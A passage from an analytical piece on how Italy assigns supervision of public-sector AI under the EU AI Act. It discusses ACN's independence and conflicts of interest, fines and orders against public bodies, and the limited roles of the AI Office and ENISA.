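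None of these conditions would give the Garante general supervision of benefits systems. The question remains whether ACN is independent enough to inspect other parts of the state. In the foreword to ACN's annual report, its director Bruno Frattasi writes that the government has supported the agency and directed its action. Such direction is normal for an agency that defends the country against cyberattacks, but it is awkward if the agency may also have to suspend a project that a minister supports.

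The July draft would have tied ACN to the government in other ways. The prime minister was to issue a decree, proposed by ACN, regulating how the agency carried out inspections. A coordination committee at the prime minister's office could set a common direction for guidelines and agreements between authorities. Its permanent members are the heads of ACN, AgID and the government's digital department. Financial supervisors attend only when the committee discusses their affairs.

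ACN may also have to judge its own advice, because it contributed to the cybersecurity chapter of Italy's guidelines on AI in public administration. If a ministry followed that chapter and was attacked anyway, ACN would have to decide whether the ministry had done enough. ACN also sits on the governing bodies of state-backed funds that may invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. It could later have to inspect some of those companies.

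The government could reduce these conflicts by giving ACN's inspectors their own budget and a director with a fixed term, and by keeping them out of investment decisions. It could also require ACN to publish its reasons when it closes a case against a public body. The AI Act gives citizens the right to complain, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and request technical tests. These rights help only if the inspectors act on complaints against ministries as readily as those against companies.

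A separate regulator with access to the cybersecurity body's laboratory seems better for a country that has yet to choose. This keeps the expertise together without making victims report attacks to the body that inspects them, though a regulator run by the government would need the same safeguards for its independence. Italy has already given the role to ACN, and moving it again would waste time and staff. Most high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so ACN can still separate its CSIRT from its inspectors before many cases arrive.

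### What a public body risks

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems. The limits are €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. A ministry has no turnover in the ordinary sense, so the fixed amounts matter more. Under Article 99(8), each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

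The GDPR also lets member states decide whether to fine public authorities, and Germany generally exempts its own from fines for data protection breaches. The Italian government counts public authorities among the deployers its draft covers. In describing the article on fines, it mentions special treatment for individuals, smaller companies and start-ups, but not for public bodies.

Fining a public body moves money around within the state. Under the Italian draft, fines that ACN imposes would go to the treasury and then to ACN's own budget, primarily to fund supervision. A benefits authority could lose money it needed to repair its system, while ACN, its inspector, gained some. Even if ACN never let this influence a decision, leaving such fines in the general budget would be safer.

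Measures other than fines may work better on public bodies. For minor breaches, the Italian draft would let authorities order an offender to stop or, once the breach had ended, publish it and the offender's name. Anyone who ignored an order would face a fine up to a third higher, within the legal maximum. The authority would also publish its fines, but would leave out names if including them could create a cybersecurity risk. For a benefits authority, an order to switch off a faulty scoring system could be more disruptive than a fine, because caseworkers would have to take over thousands of cases.

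### What the AI Office and ENISA do

The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and many of the systems they build on their own models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers. The Italian draft doesn't change these powers, so ACN could inspect how a ministry used a high-risk system but would have to ask the AI Office about the model inside it. Article 75 gives the AI Office up to 30 days to supply information that a national authority can't obtain itself, which is a long time during an attack.

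ENISA advises, but it has no power to inspect or fine anyone under the AI Act. Every three months it receives anonymous, combined summaries of significant incidents under NIS2. These may show that attacks on public administration are rising, but not that ten ministries used the same AI assistant.

The Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would expand ENISA's operational work. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and incidents, provide more services for managing vulnerabilities, and work with Europol and the CSIRTs to help organisations recover from ransomware. National authorities would still enforce NIS2, and the proposal would not make ENISA a supervisor of government AI.

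If attackers exploited an assistant used in several countries, the AI Office might be able to compel its developer to act, while the CSIRTs could warn the government offices that used it. Italy's ACN takes part in both the network of CSIRTs and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act, so it could pass a warning between them quickly. In Germany or Ireland, two agencies would need to agree on which of them passes on the warning.
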